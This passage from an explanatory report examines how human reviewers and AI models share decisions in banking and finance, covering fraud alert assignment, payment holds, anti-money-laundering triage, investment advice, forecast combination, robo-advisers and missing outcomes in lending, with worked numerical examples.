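During training, the system gives more weight to expensive mistakes. In the main test, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudster. At that ratio, it makes sense to reject anyone whose chance of being a fraudster exceeds about 5%.

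Finally, the system divides up a batch of alerts, such as a day's work. It gives each analyst a set number of cases and looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions. In this hypothetical batch, each analyst has time for one alert, and the percentages are the estimated chances of a correct decision.

| | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 60% | 95% | 90% |
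| Alert 2 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Alert 3 | 95% | 97% | 80% |

If the system took the alerts in order and gave each to the best person still available, analyst A would get alert 1. Nobody left would have more than a 60% chance of judging alert 2 correctly, and the model would take alert 3. The expected number of mistakes would be 0.5. Giving alert 1 to analyst B and alert 2 to analyst A would reduce it to 0.25. Analyst A is also slightly better than the model at alert 3, but is more useful on alert 2.

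Alves and colleagues tested the method on artificial bank account applications, generated from real ones, with nine simulated analysts. The table gives the total penalty for mistakes per 100 alerts, where accepting one fraudster counts as 1. In the "more alerts" case, the researchers set the first model to flag 15% of honest applicants instead of 5%.

| Who decided the alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
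|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the system rejected them all) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by an earlier method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by the new method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The new method cost 26% less than the model alone in the first case and 20% less in the second. Random assignment alone cut the cost by 13%, so about half or more of the reduction came from including the analysts. That part of the reduction is weak evidence about real analysts, because the researchers designed the simulated ones so that each would, on average, do better than rejecting every alert.

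The evidence for better assignment is somewhat stronger, because the algorithm had to learn each simulated analyst's weaknesses from about 2,900 past decisions. Even so, the researchers generated the analysts' errors by formula from the facts in the application and the first model's score. Real analysts' decisions may also depend on things those data don't record, such as a phone call to the customer or a bad day. In one of six scenarios, where rejecting an honest customer carried a very small penalty, the method did no better than random assignment. The tests also gave the model only about a tenth of the alerts, so they do not show how much human review a bank should pay for.

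*FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a larger dataset for such tests, with 50 analysts and 300 scenarios, but these analysts are also simulated. Newer methods don't assume that the firm already has a good record of each person's ability. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that estimates abilities while the system is running and keeps each agent within a long-run workload limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers a language model that can pass cases to busy experts. Its method receives feedback on whether a decision was right only after an expert has finished reviewing it, and it penalizes waiting time.

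Assigning alerts by skill can distort the records that a bank might use to judge its staff. If the best analyst gets the hardest alerts, that analyst's error rate may rise above a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for training.

### Holding a payment so that someone can look at it

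Even the right analyst can do little once the money has gone. Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month and settles them in seconds. The sender's bank can't reverse a settled transfer. The victim can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank can return only what is still in the account. In 2025, this procedure recovered 9% of the value of accepted claims. In one case from the central bank's training material, fraudsters moved 863,000 reais through four layers of accounts in under five hours, and the money left the first accounts within two to four minutes.

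A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious outgoing transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the transfer goes through. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated how this deadline interacts with the number of analysts. When the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired before anyone resolved them. Moving more of those hours to busy times, without adding any, reduced this to 2%.

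Here is how an expiry rate of 52% would change the earlier example of a million payments, assuming that frauds and honest payments are equally likely to expire.

| What happens to the 10,790 alerts | Frauds stopped | Honest payments blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank blocks them all | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Analysts review them all | 720 | 999 | 42% |
| 52% expire and go through | 346 | 480 | 42% |
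| 52% expire and the bank refuses them | 762 | 5,674 | 12% |

When payments that nobody reviews in time are allowed through, recall falls to 35%, but precision (the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent) stays the same. A manager who checked only precision would see no problem. Refusing these payments would stop more fraud, but most of the customers affected would be honest.

Zeimarani and colleagues also compared a fixed rule, which automatically blocked the most suspicious transfers and sent others to analysts, with a rule that sent analysts fewer alerts as their queue grew. The fixed rule did better with six analysts, but its advantage disappeared with three. A bank that cuts its fraud team may therefore need to change its rule for sending alerts to analysts.

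These results depend on assumptions about the analysts. The researchers matched several features of the simulation to central bank data, including the recovery rate, but they had no public source for how fast or how well people review alerts. They assumed that analysts would take a median of six minutes per case and would recognise 85% of frauds in which a criminal had taken over an account, but only 55% of those in which the criminal had persuaded the customer to pay. The difference is plausible, because a payment that the real customer makes on their own phone leaves fewer technical traces. Extra time on these cases may therefore help only if the analyst uses it to learn something new, for instance by asking the customer what the payment is for.

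Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, argue that banks should slow risky payments so that people can intervene. They describe an employee in Hong Kong who sent money to fraudsters after a video call with convincing fakes of his senior executives. Some frauds of this kind lead to a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact. They propose pausing a payment and calling in a person when models disagree, which makes sense if the models learned from sufficiently different data.

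Their evidence that delay works is thin. They cite British figures for fraud in which the victim is tricked into making the payment. Cases fell by 20% in 2024 and losses by 2%, after banks invested in detection and in ways to interrupt payments. Many other things could have changed that year, and because losses fell much less than cases, the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. A bank could test a delay more directly by randomly choosing which moderately suspicious payments to hold, then comparing fraud losses and customer complaints between the two groups.

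### Suspicion is not proof of money laundering

Fraud usually has a victim who complains, so the bank eventually learns about many of its mistakes. According to *Real-time dynamic graph learning with temporal attention for financial fraud detection*, the Chinese payments company Ant Financial uses automatic rules and manual checks to confirm whether a transaction in its cashback scheme was fraudulent, which often takes up to a month.

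Money laundering, which disguises the criminal origin of money, often has no victim who would notice the payment. A monitoring system might raise an alert because a restaurant deposits more cash than usual, though the restaurant may just have had a good month. If an analyst escalates the alert instead of closing it, the bank may file a report with the authorities. To file, the bank must suspect a crime but does not have to prove one. The authorities may never investigate, and the bank often doesn't hear the result if they do.

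A model trained to predict which alerts led to reports therefore learns to imitate the people who filed them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 100 involve laundering. Analysts report 150 alerts, including 60 of the laundering cases and 90 lawful ones. A model that copied the analysts exactly would score 100% against their decisions while missing 40% of the laundering cases. If a model instead flagged exactly the 100 laundering cases, it would differ from the analysts' decisions on 130 alerts and score 87%.

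Such records are even worse for measuring overrides, because if the analyst's decision is also the standard for accuracy, every override is correct by definition. A closed alert looks like a correct decision unless the case happens to come up again, and a bank that fears a penalty for missing laundering may report customers on weak grounds. High accuracy against filed reports can show that a model would reproduce the bank's current practice at low cost. To find out whether the model or the analysts detect laundering, the bank would need evidence from outside that process, such as confirmed criminal cases or a thorough second investigation of randomly chosen alerts.

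### Language models that sort alerts

Language models can gather the account history, summarise it and recommend whether to close an alert or escalate it. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that has to tie its reasoning to retrieved evidence, and that checks whether changing the relevant facts would change its decision. Its best version scored 0.98 for valid citations and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported its claims. Its F1 score for escalations was 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

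F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall were equal, the system would miss 38 of every 100 alerts that deserved escalation and escalate 38 others unnecessarily. A well-documented recommendation can therefore be wrong, and good citations might make an analyst less likely to question it. These scores measure the system's own output and do not show whether an investigator would make better decisions by using it.

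*AMLBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on a different part of the work, tracing money through blockchain records after 24 real incidents. The main test used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and allowed it up to 50 rounds of queries and decisions per case. The largest case, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, has about 2.62 million transfer records. An agent that could trace money through that many records might save investigators a lot of time. But the agent starts from a known incident, whereas an analyst with a bank alert first has to decide whether anything is wrong.

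Claims about savings in bank operations rest on weaker evidence. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank with 800 fraud alerts a day, about 90% of them false. In their example, an AI assistant would cut the number needing manual review to fewer than 400 and the time for each from 15 minutes to 9. That would reduce the work from 200 hours a day to 60, and the bank would still catch essentially all the fraud it had detected before. Their source for the halving of alerts is a blog post by DataBahn, a software company, about reducing the volume of computer logs. Filtering out routine log entries is much easier than deciding which suspicious payments are safe to ignore.

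Jagtiani and colleagues propose switching the assistant to read-only mode if it does not improve on the old process within four weeks. It would have to reduce unnecessary escalations and handling time without increasing missed fraud. The bank can measure the first two within days. To measure missed fraud, it would have to wait for customers to complain and have people investigate a sample of the alerts the assistant recommended closing.

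## Human adjustment of investment advice and forecasts

Investors usually find out how a decision turned out, whereas a bank that reports suspected money laundering may never learn whether it was right. Share prices are public, and a borrower either repays or defaults. Telling good judgement from luck is harder, because sound investments often lose money and careless ones often make money.

The meaning of accuracy also depends on what the person is adjusting. A forecast is accurate if it is close to the outcome. An analyst who predicts a share price of 50 is off by 5 if the price reaches 55. Investors judge a portfolio by its return after costs, compared with what they could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Advice is good if it suits the client, who may reasonably prefer a safer investment with a lower return, and if it is convincing enough that the client follows it.

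### How luck hides skill

Take a portfolio manager who overrules a model and adds two percentage points a year to its return on average. That would be a large improvement, but the manager's contribution will vary, say with a standard deviation of eight points from year to year. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 8/√*n*. By the usual test, an average gain is distinguishable from chance when it is about twice its standard error. For a gain of two points, this means

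2 = 2 × 8/√*n*, so *n* = 64 years.

The table shows how often such a manager would be ahead of the model after different periods, assuming yearly results are independent and normally distributed.

| Years of results | Manager who adds two points a year | Manager who adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 79% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

After three years, one in three skilled managers would be behind the model, and about 12 of every 100 managers with no skill would have beaten it every year. A firm learns faster from thousands of separate forecasts or loans than from the return of one fund, if the results do not all depend on the same market movement.

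### Bankers with the last word on advice

Some investment services market human involvement as an advantage. Vanguard's hybrid service, for example, combines automated advice with access to a person, while its competitor Wealthfront is fully automated. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested what a person adds at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans.

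The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform. It predicted default from the loan's amount, term, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and occupation. It was right about 73% of the loans it had not seen. It recommended investing when the expected payoff was more than the money the customer would keep by not investing.

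In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk class, on a seven-step scale from extremely low to extremely high. The researchers hid whether the AI recommended investing so that the bankers would weigh the risk rather than copy an answer. The bankers had the same seven facts as the AI and could not speak to the borrower, so they lacked the private information that seems to help loan officers.

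The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's in about 59% of cases at first and in 70% after they saw the risk class. Their final advice therefore differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. It was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. If *q* is the override precision, the formula for the effect of overrides gives

−0.03 = 0.30 × (2*q* − 1), so *q* = 45%.

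Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. However, the reported significance level suggests that the bankers' true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. The study was too small to rule out a modest harm.

The comparison may also put the AI at a disadvantage, because it maximised the expected payoff, while the bankers earned ten euros for a correct recommendation. A loan that turns 100 euros into 125 if the borrower repays, and into nothing otherwise, is worth making only if the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. At 75%, the AI would advise against the loan, and the researchers would count that advice as wrong in the three cases out of four where the borrower repays. A banker paid for correct answers should recommend the same loan. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect these different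 rewards rather than different estimates of the chance of repayment.

### Customers listened to the banker

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at the two branches where the bankers worked. The analysis covers 130 of them. For each of ten loans, participants had 100 euros to invest or keep, and they decided once before receiving advice and once after. At least a tenth of the participants would be paid according to the actual result of one of their decisions, chosen at random.

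The researchers randomly divided the customers into three groups. One received the AI's advice, and another received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. The last group received the same banker's advice, but nobody told them that the AI had been involved.

The "banker" advice was the most common recommendation among the roughly 11 bankers who judged each loan. The researchers used it because the savings bank wanted every customer in a group to get the same advice. Pooling the bankers' opinions would cancel out some individual mistakes, so a customer who met a single banker might well get worse advice. The AI's advice and the pooled advice were each right on seven of the ten loans.

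On four of the loans, the two sets of advice were identical in both recommendation and risk class. They allow the cleanest comparison.

| Decisions that matched the advice | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Customers advised by the AI | 69% | 68% |
| Customers advised by a banker who used the AI | 65% | 79% |

The AI's advice had almost no overall effect on whether customers agreed with it, while the same advice from a banker raised agreement by 14 points. After adjusting for the customers' characteristics and first decisions, Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement increased agreement by 15.5 points. The effect was 21 points on riskier loans and 9 points on safer ones, though the latter could be due to chance.

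Customers followed the banker's advice about as often whether or not they knew about the AI. The banker alone seems to have persuaded them, rather than the combination of banker and AI.

The information the bank gave customers may explain part of the difference. Those advised by the AI read that it had identified 70% of defaulters in a test. Those advised by a banker read this too, but they were also told that the banker's commission gave the banker no incentive to mislead them. That assurance might have persuaded people by itself.

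The researchers addressed this problem in a 2024 online experiment, and their analysis included 87 participants. Both groups received identical advice, read descriptions of similar length and learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Naming a banker as the source still raised agreement, but by only 7 points. That is less than half the estimate from the branches, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish a clear difference.

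Participants in the online experiment had expected an AI to be right 69% of the time, a banker 65%, and a banker using AI 76%. The results changed little after accounting for their expectations of the AI and of a banker using it. Emotional trust, measured by questions such as whether people felt comfortable relying on the adviser, explained more. A banker's involvement increased this trust most among people who were unsure of their own decisions. However, participants answered the trust questions after making their choices, so some may have reported trusting an adviser because they had just followed its advice.

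A bank might get the same response by having a banker explain the AI's advice without changing it. This would avoid bad overrides. But both experiments told people that the banker made the final recommendation, so they do not show whether customers would trust a banker who passed on the AI's advice unchanged.

### Better decisions from equally accurate advice

A person can leave the accuracy of advice unchanged and still improve decisions by getting more people to follow it. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *b* the share of decisions that customers would get right by themselves, and *f* the share of decisions in which they adopt the advice. If they adopt good and bad advice equally readily, then

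share of customers' decisions that are right = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*.

These hypothetical figures assume that customers get 55% of decisions right without help.

| Source of advice | Advice that is right | Advice that customers adopt | Customers' decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 40% | 62% |
| Banker using the AI | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| AI alone, with a poor model | 50% | 40% | 53% |
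| Banker using the poor model | 50% | 60% | 52% |

In the first pair of rows, the banker makes the advice slightly worse but improves the customers' decisions. A bank that tested only the advice would wrongly conclude that the banker did harm. In the second pair, the banker persuades people to follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about poor advice.

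It is less clear whether the savings bank's customers benefited. The researchers report that payoffs were 44.92% higher for customers advised by a banker than for those advised by the AI. This cannot mean 45% more money, because on these ten loans someone who made every decision correctly would have averaged about 142 euros per loan, and someone who never invested would have kept 100.

The percentage comes from an analysis of log(payoff + 1). On that scale, the difference between 0 and 100 euros is more than five times as large as the difference between 100 and 231 euros, the highest possible payoff. The measure therefore mostly reflects whether customers lost their whole stake.

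The result also rests on only four loans. The analysis adjusts for every combination of loan and advice, so it can effectively compare the two groups only on loans for which both received the same advice. The advice was right on all four. The gain came from the two riskier loans, both of which defaulted. Customers who heard from a banker were more likely to avoid them, which was a real benefit, but the comparison leaves out every loan on which the advice was wrong.

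The researchers' payoff formula and the details of the ten loans are enough to calculate what simple strategies would have earned. The last column shows the results if one particular borrower had defaulted instead of repaying.

| Strategy | Average payoff per loan (euros) | If one more borrower had defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Never invest | 100 | 100 |
| Follow the AI | 107 | 107 |
| Follow the banker | 111 | 111 |
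| Invest in every loan | 112 | 88 |

The AI and the banker were right equally often but not on the same loans. Of two profitable loans, the AI recommended only the one that earned 73 euros, and the banker recommended only the one that earned 110 euros.

Investing in every loan did slightly better than following either adviser because of one five-year loan at 18.25% interest. The AI estimated the risk of default at 80% to 90%, and both advisers recommended against the loan, but the borrower repaid, turning 100 euros into 231. The advice counts as a mistake, though it may have been sensible. If the borrower had defaulted, investing in every loan would have been the worst strategy in the table.

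Across all three groups, the customers themselves averaged about 115 euros per loan before the advice and 111 after it. Ten loans are far too few to show whether following the advice made or lost them money. The study is good evidence that customers listen to a banker more than to an AI, but weak evidence on how much they gain by doing so.

### A model that uses analysts' forecasts

Stock analysts have more opportunity than the savings bank's advisers to know something that a model does not. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared human analysts with an "AI analyst" trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. The comparison used target prices, the levels that analysts expect shares to reach, usually within a year. In an earlier version of the study, the AI beat 54.5% of the target prices that analysts issued between 2001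 and 2018, according to figures the researchers gave in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023).

The researchers then added the analysts' own forecasts to the model's inputs. The expanded model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts, 3.3 points more than the AI alone, and it did better than the AI alone in most years. The improvement is modest, but so was the AI's original lead, since the analysts had the better forecast in nearly half of the comparisons.

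The model took each analyst's forecast as an input and learned from past results how to use it. No analyst worked with the model or overruled it, although an article by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024), where Cao works, presents the result as humans teaming up with machines. Giving a person the final say is very different, because an override replaces the recommendation completely, while a model can use part of a forecast.

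The simplest way to combine two forecasts is to average them. Let *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ be the typical sizes of the two forecasts' errors (their standard deviations), *ρ* the correlation between the errors, and *w* the weight on the first forecast. If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, then

typical error of the average = √(*w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

If the AI is typically off by 10, the analyst by 12, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, an equally weighted average of their forecasts is typically off by about 9.5. The analyst improves the result despite being less accurate than the AI. If the analyst replaced the AI's forecast every time the two disagreed, the typical error would be 12. The model that Cao and colleagues used is more flexible than a simple average and could, for example, correct for analysts who are consistently too optimistic.

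The benefit of combining forecasts depends on the analyst and the AI making different mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the same average would be off by 11, which is worse than the AI alone. Analysts who start basing their forecasts on an AI's output may therefore become more accurate individually but contribute less to a combined model.

The experiment shows that analysts' forecasts contained information that the model lacked, but not that analysts could recognise when to overrule the model. An investment firm could record its analysts' opinions before they see the model's forecast, then add those opinions to the model's data. This would use what the analysts know without letting them make the final forecast.

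### Where analysts do better

According to Cao and colleagues, people outperform the AI when institutional knowledge is crucial, for example with companies that are in financial distress or have many intangible assets, such as brands or patents. The value of a distressed company may depend on how its creditors negotiate, which is hard to judge from its past accounts. The AI does better when information is transparent but voluminous, as with a company that publishes long and detailed reports. The pattern was similar in trade credit, where suppliers improved on the model's recommendations mainly for private companies with little public data.

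Adding the analysts' forecasts also substantially reduced extreme errors. This matters because a model can beat most of the analysts' forecasts and still be very wrong on the rest. In a hypothetical set of ten companies, the AI is off by 4 and the analyst by 5 on nine of them, and the AI is off by 60 and the analyst by 10 on the tenth. The AI is more accurate on nine of the ten, but its average error is 9.6, compared with 5.5 for the analyst. An investor with a large holding in the tenth company would have done much better with the analyst's forecast.

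Cao and colleagues also found that analysts whose employers had built up AI capabilities caught up with the AI after "alternative data" became available. These data come from outside a company's own reports, for example from satellite images or card payments. The finding suggests that analysts can benefit from working with AI tools. But the firms that invested in AI may also have attracted better analysts or given them more support, so the technology may not fully explain the improvement.

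The forecasts in the 2023 article end in 2018, before language models could answer questions about an annual report. Those models may have reduced the analysts' advantage with intangible assets, where much of the evidence is in text. They are less likely to have removed the advantage analysts get from unrecorded conversations.

### Investors who switch the model off

Private investors can also intervene by deciding when to use a model. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Human–Robot Interaction*, using a large Chinese platform where individuals lend to other people. In April 2015 the platform launched a free robo-adviser, a service that invests a customer's money automatically. It estimated each loan's risk of default and chose loans to match the risk level the lender had selected. Lenders could turn it off at any time and pick loans themselves.

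The researchers had records of 4,374 lenders from January 2015 to June 2016, of whom 63% used the robo-adviser at least once. Lenders who had suffered more defaults on their own loans before the launch, and so might have needed the service most, were less likely to adopt it, perhaps because the losses had made them wary of the whole market.

Once lenders were using the robo-adviser, they gave it a smaller share of their new loans when more of its loans had defaulted the previous month, and a larger share when more of the loans they had chosen themselves had defaulted. The return they had earned made no detectable difference, although their monthly report showed that too.

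The robo-adviser's share fell by only about 1.4 percentage points on average when defaults nearly tripled. Ge and colleagues write that 1% more defaults lowered the share by 1.4%, but they measured defaults on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of one unit is nearly a tripling.

Reacting to a single month is still hard to justify. If a portfolio averages two defaults a month and they happen independently, it will have four or more in about one month out of seven by chance. A lender who switches off the robo-adviser after each of those months is mostly reacting to random variation.

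Lenders whose use of the robo-adviser varied more earned lower returns, whether they were mainly increasing or decreasing it. Ge and colleagues estimate that a lender with 350,000 yuan invested would lose about 235 yuan a year, less than 0.1% of the investment, if the variation rose by 10%. They conclude that "it seems better to let the algorithms do the work".

Their evidence does not support such a general conclusion. The lenders chose how often to change the robo-adviser's selections, so those who did so often may also have been worse at picking loans. The researchers compared lenders with similar ages, experience and investments, but they had no measure of financial knowledge and could not see which loans the robo-adviser had passed over.

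Bad luck in judging the robo-adviser would not by itself explain the result, because the analysis holds the average share of robo-adviser loans constant. Suppose the robo-adviser earns 1% a month and the lender's own choices earn 0.8%. A lender who always gives the robo-adviser half of the money earns 0.9% a month, and a lender who gives it everything in alternate months earns the same on average. Lenders who switched more often would therefore earn less only if they switched at bad moments or differed from other lenders in some other way.

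The researchers' figures also show that lenders who gave the robo-adviser a larger share of their money earned lower returns, after adjusting for the interest rate and term of their loans. The difference may again come from the kind of people who relied on the service. But these figures are as much a reason to use the algorithm less as the figures on switching are a reason to leave it alone.

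## Missing outcomes and the limits of existing records

The study of the Chinese robo-adviser had no data on the loans that the service passed over. A bank has the same gap in its records whenever it refuses an applicant, because it keeps the file but never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave the modern statement of this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. People's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, so the observed cases are not a random sample. In bail cases, for example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them.

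D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a microlender. A model was easy to check when it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loan and the lender had recorded the repayments. But when the model would have approved someone the officers refused, there were no repayments to check it against.

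### One hundred disputed applicants

Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 applications and the bank later runs a model on the same files. The officer and the model each approve 700 applicants, including 650 whom both approve. Another 50 were approved only by the officer, 50 would have been approved only by the model, and 250 are refused by both. The officer and the model are equally accurate on the 900 applicants where they agree, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the other 100.

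Of the 50 whom only the officer approved, 6 defaulted. The 50 whom only the model would have approved never received a loan, so the number who would have defaulted, *d*, could be anything from 0 to 50. On the disputed cases, the officer was right 44 + *d* times and the model 6 + (50 − *d*) times, so

officer's correct decisions − model's correct decisions = 2*d* − 12.

The table uses the earlier figures of 5,000 lost on a default and 500 earned on a good loan.

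| Defaults among the 50 (*d*) | Officer's correct decisions, compared with the model's | Officer's profit, compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −33,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +8 | +22,000 |
| 50 | +88 | +242,000 |

The officer did better than the model if *d* is more than 6 and worse if it is less, but the bank's records don't contain *d*. Accuracy and profit have the same break-even point here only because the officer and the model approve the same number of people.

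By D'Amour's formula, the width of such a range is twice the share of applicants whom the person refused but the model would approve, if both kinds of mistake count equally. Here the range runs from −1.2 to +8.8, a width of 10 percentage points. A bank can calculate the width before it has any repayment data.

A lender can narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants are not very different from approved ones with similar files. If 10% of the approved applicants who resemble the disputed 50 defaulted, and the bank assumes that the refused ones were at least as risky but no more than twice as risky, then *d* lies between 5 and 10, and the officer made between 2 fewer and 8 more correct decisions than the model. The range is a tenth as wide as before, but either of them could still have done better.

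Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculated bounds of this kind for 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to loans. They measured a credit score by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The score's AUC was 0.637 if applicants without loans were as risky as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. If they could be up to 1.5 times as risky, the AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705. Some applicants without loans had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere, so the assumption about their risk has to account for customers' choices as well as the bank's.

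### Approving applicants at random

The direct way to find *d* is to lend to some of the people the bank would normally refuse. Monedo (formerly Kreditech), a German fintech company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that these customers received loans without scoring. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of the random loans went bad, meaning that the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% among normally approved customers.

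Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of those Monedo refused would have failed to repay. Most refusals were therefore right, but roughly one refused applicant in five would have repaid. This estimate is rough because the research data contain 39,579 approvals and only 18,047 refusals, which would imply that more than 100% of refused applicants would have failed to repay. It must be that either the data leave out many refusals or the random sample comes from a riskier period.

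Such tests are rare and expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one other research group with a similar sample, and about 1,300 of Monedo's random loans went bad. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so its sample tested a scoring model, not the judgement of loan officers.

A bank that wants to measure the value of its officers' decisions needs to sample only the disputed group, the applicants whom the officer refuses and the model would approve. With 100 such loans and a true default rate of 20%, the estimate would have a standard error of 4 points, so the bank could just distinguish that rate from the 12% among the officer's own disputed approvals. At the earlier figures, those loans would lose the bank 60,000. If 5% of applicants fell into the disputed group and the bank approved one in five of them, it would need 10,000 applications to collect the sample. The selection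 has to be random, because an officer who could remove the worst cases would make the model look better than it is.

### Reject inference

Most lenders estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference, rather than lending to some of them to find out. The crudest version assumes that everyone refused would have defaulted. Reweighting gives more weight to approved customers who resemble refused ones. Parceling sorts refused applicants into bands by credit score and lets the lender assume a higher default rate in each band than it has seen among approved customers in the same band. A Heckman model estimates approval and repayment together to allow for unrecorded facts that influenced both.

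Kozodoi and colleagues trained a scoring model with each method and tested the models on Monedo's random loans. The last column is for a lender assumed to approve the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All assumed bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
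| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods were hardly better than ignoring refused applicants. The researchers' own method labels only refused applicants who are neither very similar to approved customers nor very different from them. It did somewhat better, but another team would have to confirm that result.

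Reject inference was more useful for judging a model than for training one. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on approved customers, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12. They then added the refused applicants, drew a random outcome for each from the default risk implied by an earlier score, and averaged over many draws. This reduced the error to 0.01. In a simulation, a model appeared to let through 1.4% bad loans when tested on approved customers, but it let through 21% when applied to everyone.

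These results may not apply to human review. Most versions of reject inference assume that two applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay, even if an officer approved one and refused the other. This ignores the officer's private knowledge, which the bank is trying to measure. If the officer refused someone because of a worrying phone call, the method will underestimate *d* and make the model look better than it is.

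Kozodoi and colleagues also ran simulations in which a hidden characteristic decided some of the cases. When it decided more than 20% of cases, the Heckman model did better than their own method. They consider that much manual intervention implausible at data-driven lenders, but at the Chinese lender where officers have the final say, the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved.

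Accounting for hidden information is also difficult. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 consumer credit applications to a German bank. The bank approved 4,000 of them, and 169 of those loans defaulted. An earlier analysis, which shares an author with the new one, had corrected for the refusals, but the new paper concludes that the data cannot establish the bias this correction was meant to remove. With no assumptions about the refused applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 1.7% to 61%.

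Applicants' records on other debts can supply some of the missing evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) judged refused mortgage applicants by whether they later defaulted on other credit. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their credit report. The method assumes that people who repay a car loan would also have repaid a mortgage. Refused applicants also have fewer payments to make, so they may look safer than they would have been with the mortgage. The method doesn't work for applicants with no other credit, and these are the people about whom an officer might have information that the model lacks.

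### Lenient and strict officers

A lender that assigns applications at random can learn from differences among its own staff. Say two officers each receive 1,000 applications. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 740 repay and 60 default. The strict officer approves 700, of whom 665 repay and 35 default. Let *R* be the number of applicants in each group who would repay if they got a loan. Random assignment makes *R* about the same for both officers, so

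lenient officer's mistakes = 60 + (*R* − 740),

strict officer's mistakes = 35 + (*R* − 665).

When the bank subtracts one officer's mistakes from the other's, *R* cancels out, so the bank can tell that the lenient officer made 50 fewer mistakes without knowing how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The strict officer still earned the bank more, 157,500 compared with 70,000. The Chinese lender that gave its 24 officers the final say assigned applications at random, so it could compare the officers this way if it knew how many applications each had received.

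Lakkaraju and colleagues evaluate a model with a method they call contraction. The researcher starts with the 800 applicants whom the lenient officer approved, since their outcomes are available, and removes the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 30 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model appears to do better than the strict officer, who had 35 defaults at the same approval rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

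Contraction assumes that the model would also have refused the 200 applicants whom the lenient officer turned down. If it would have approved some of them, their outcomes are still missing. The officer may also have refused others for reasons that are not in the file, in which case the model's results partly reflect the officer's screening. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) therefore calls contraction a heuristic. Newer bounds combine the outcomes from both officers. D'Amour explains that this gives a narrower range than using only the more lenient officer's outcomes.

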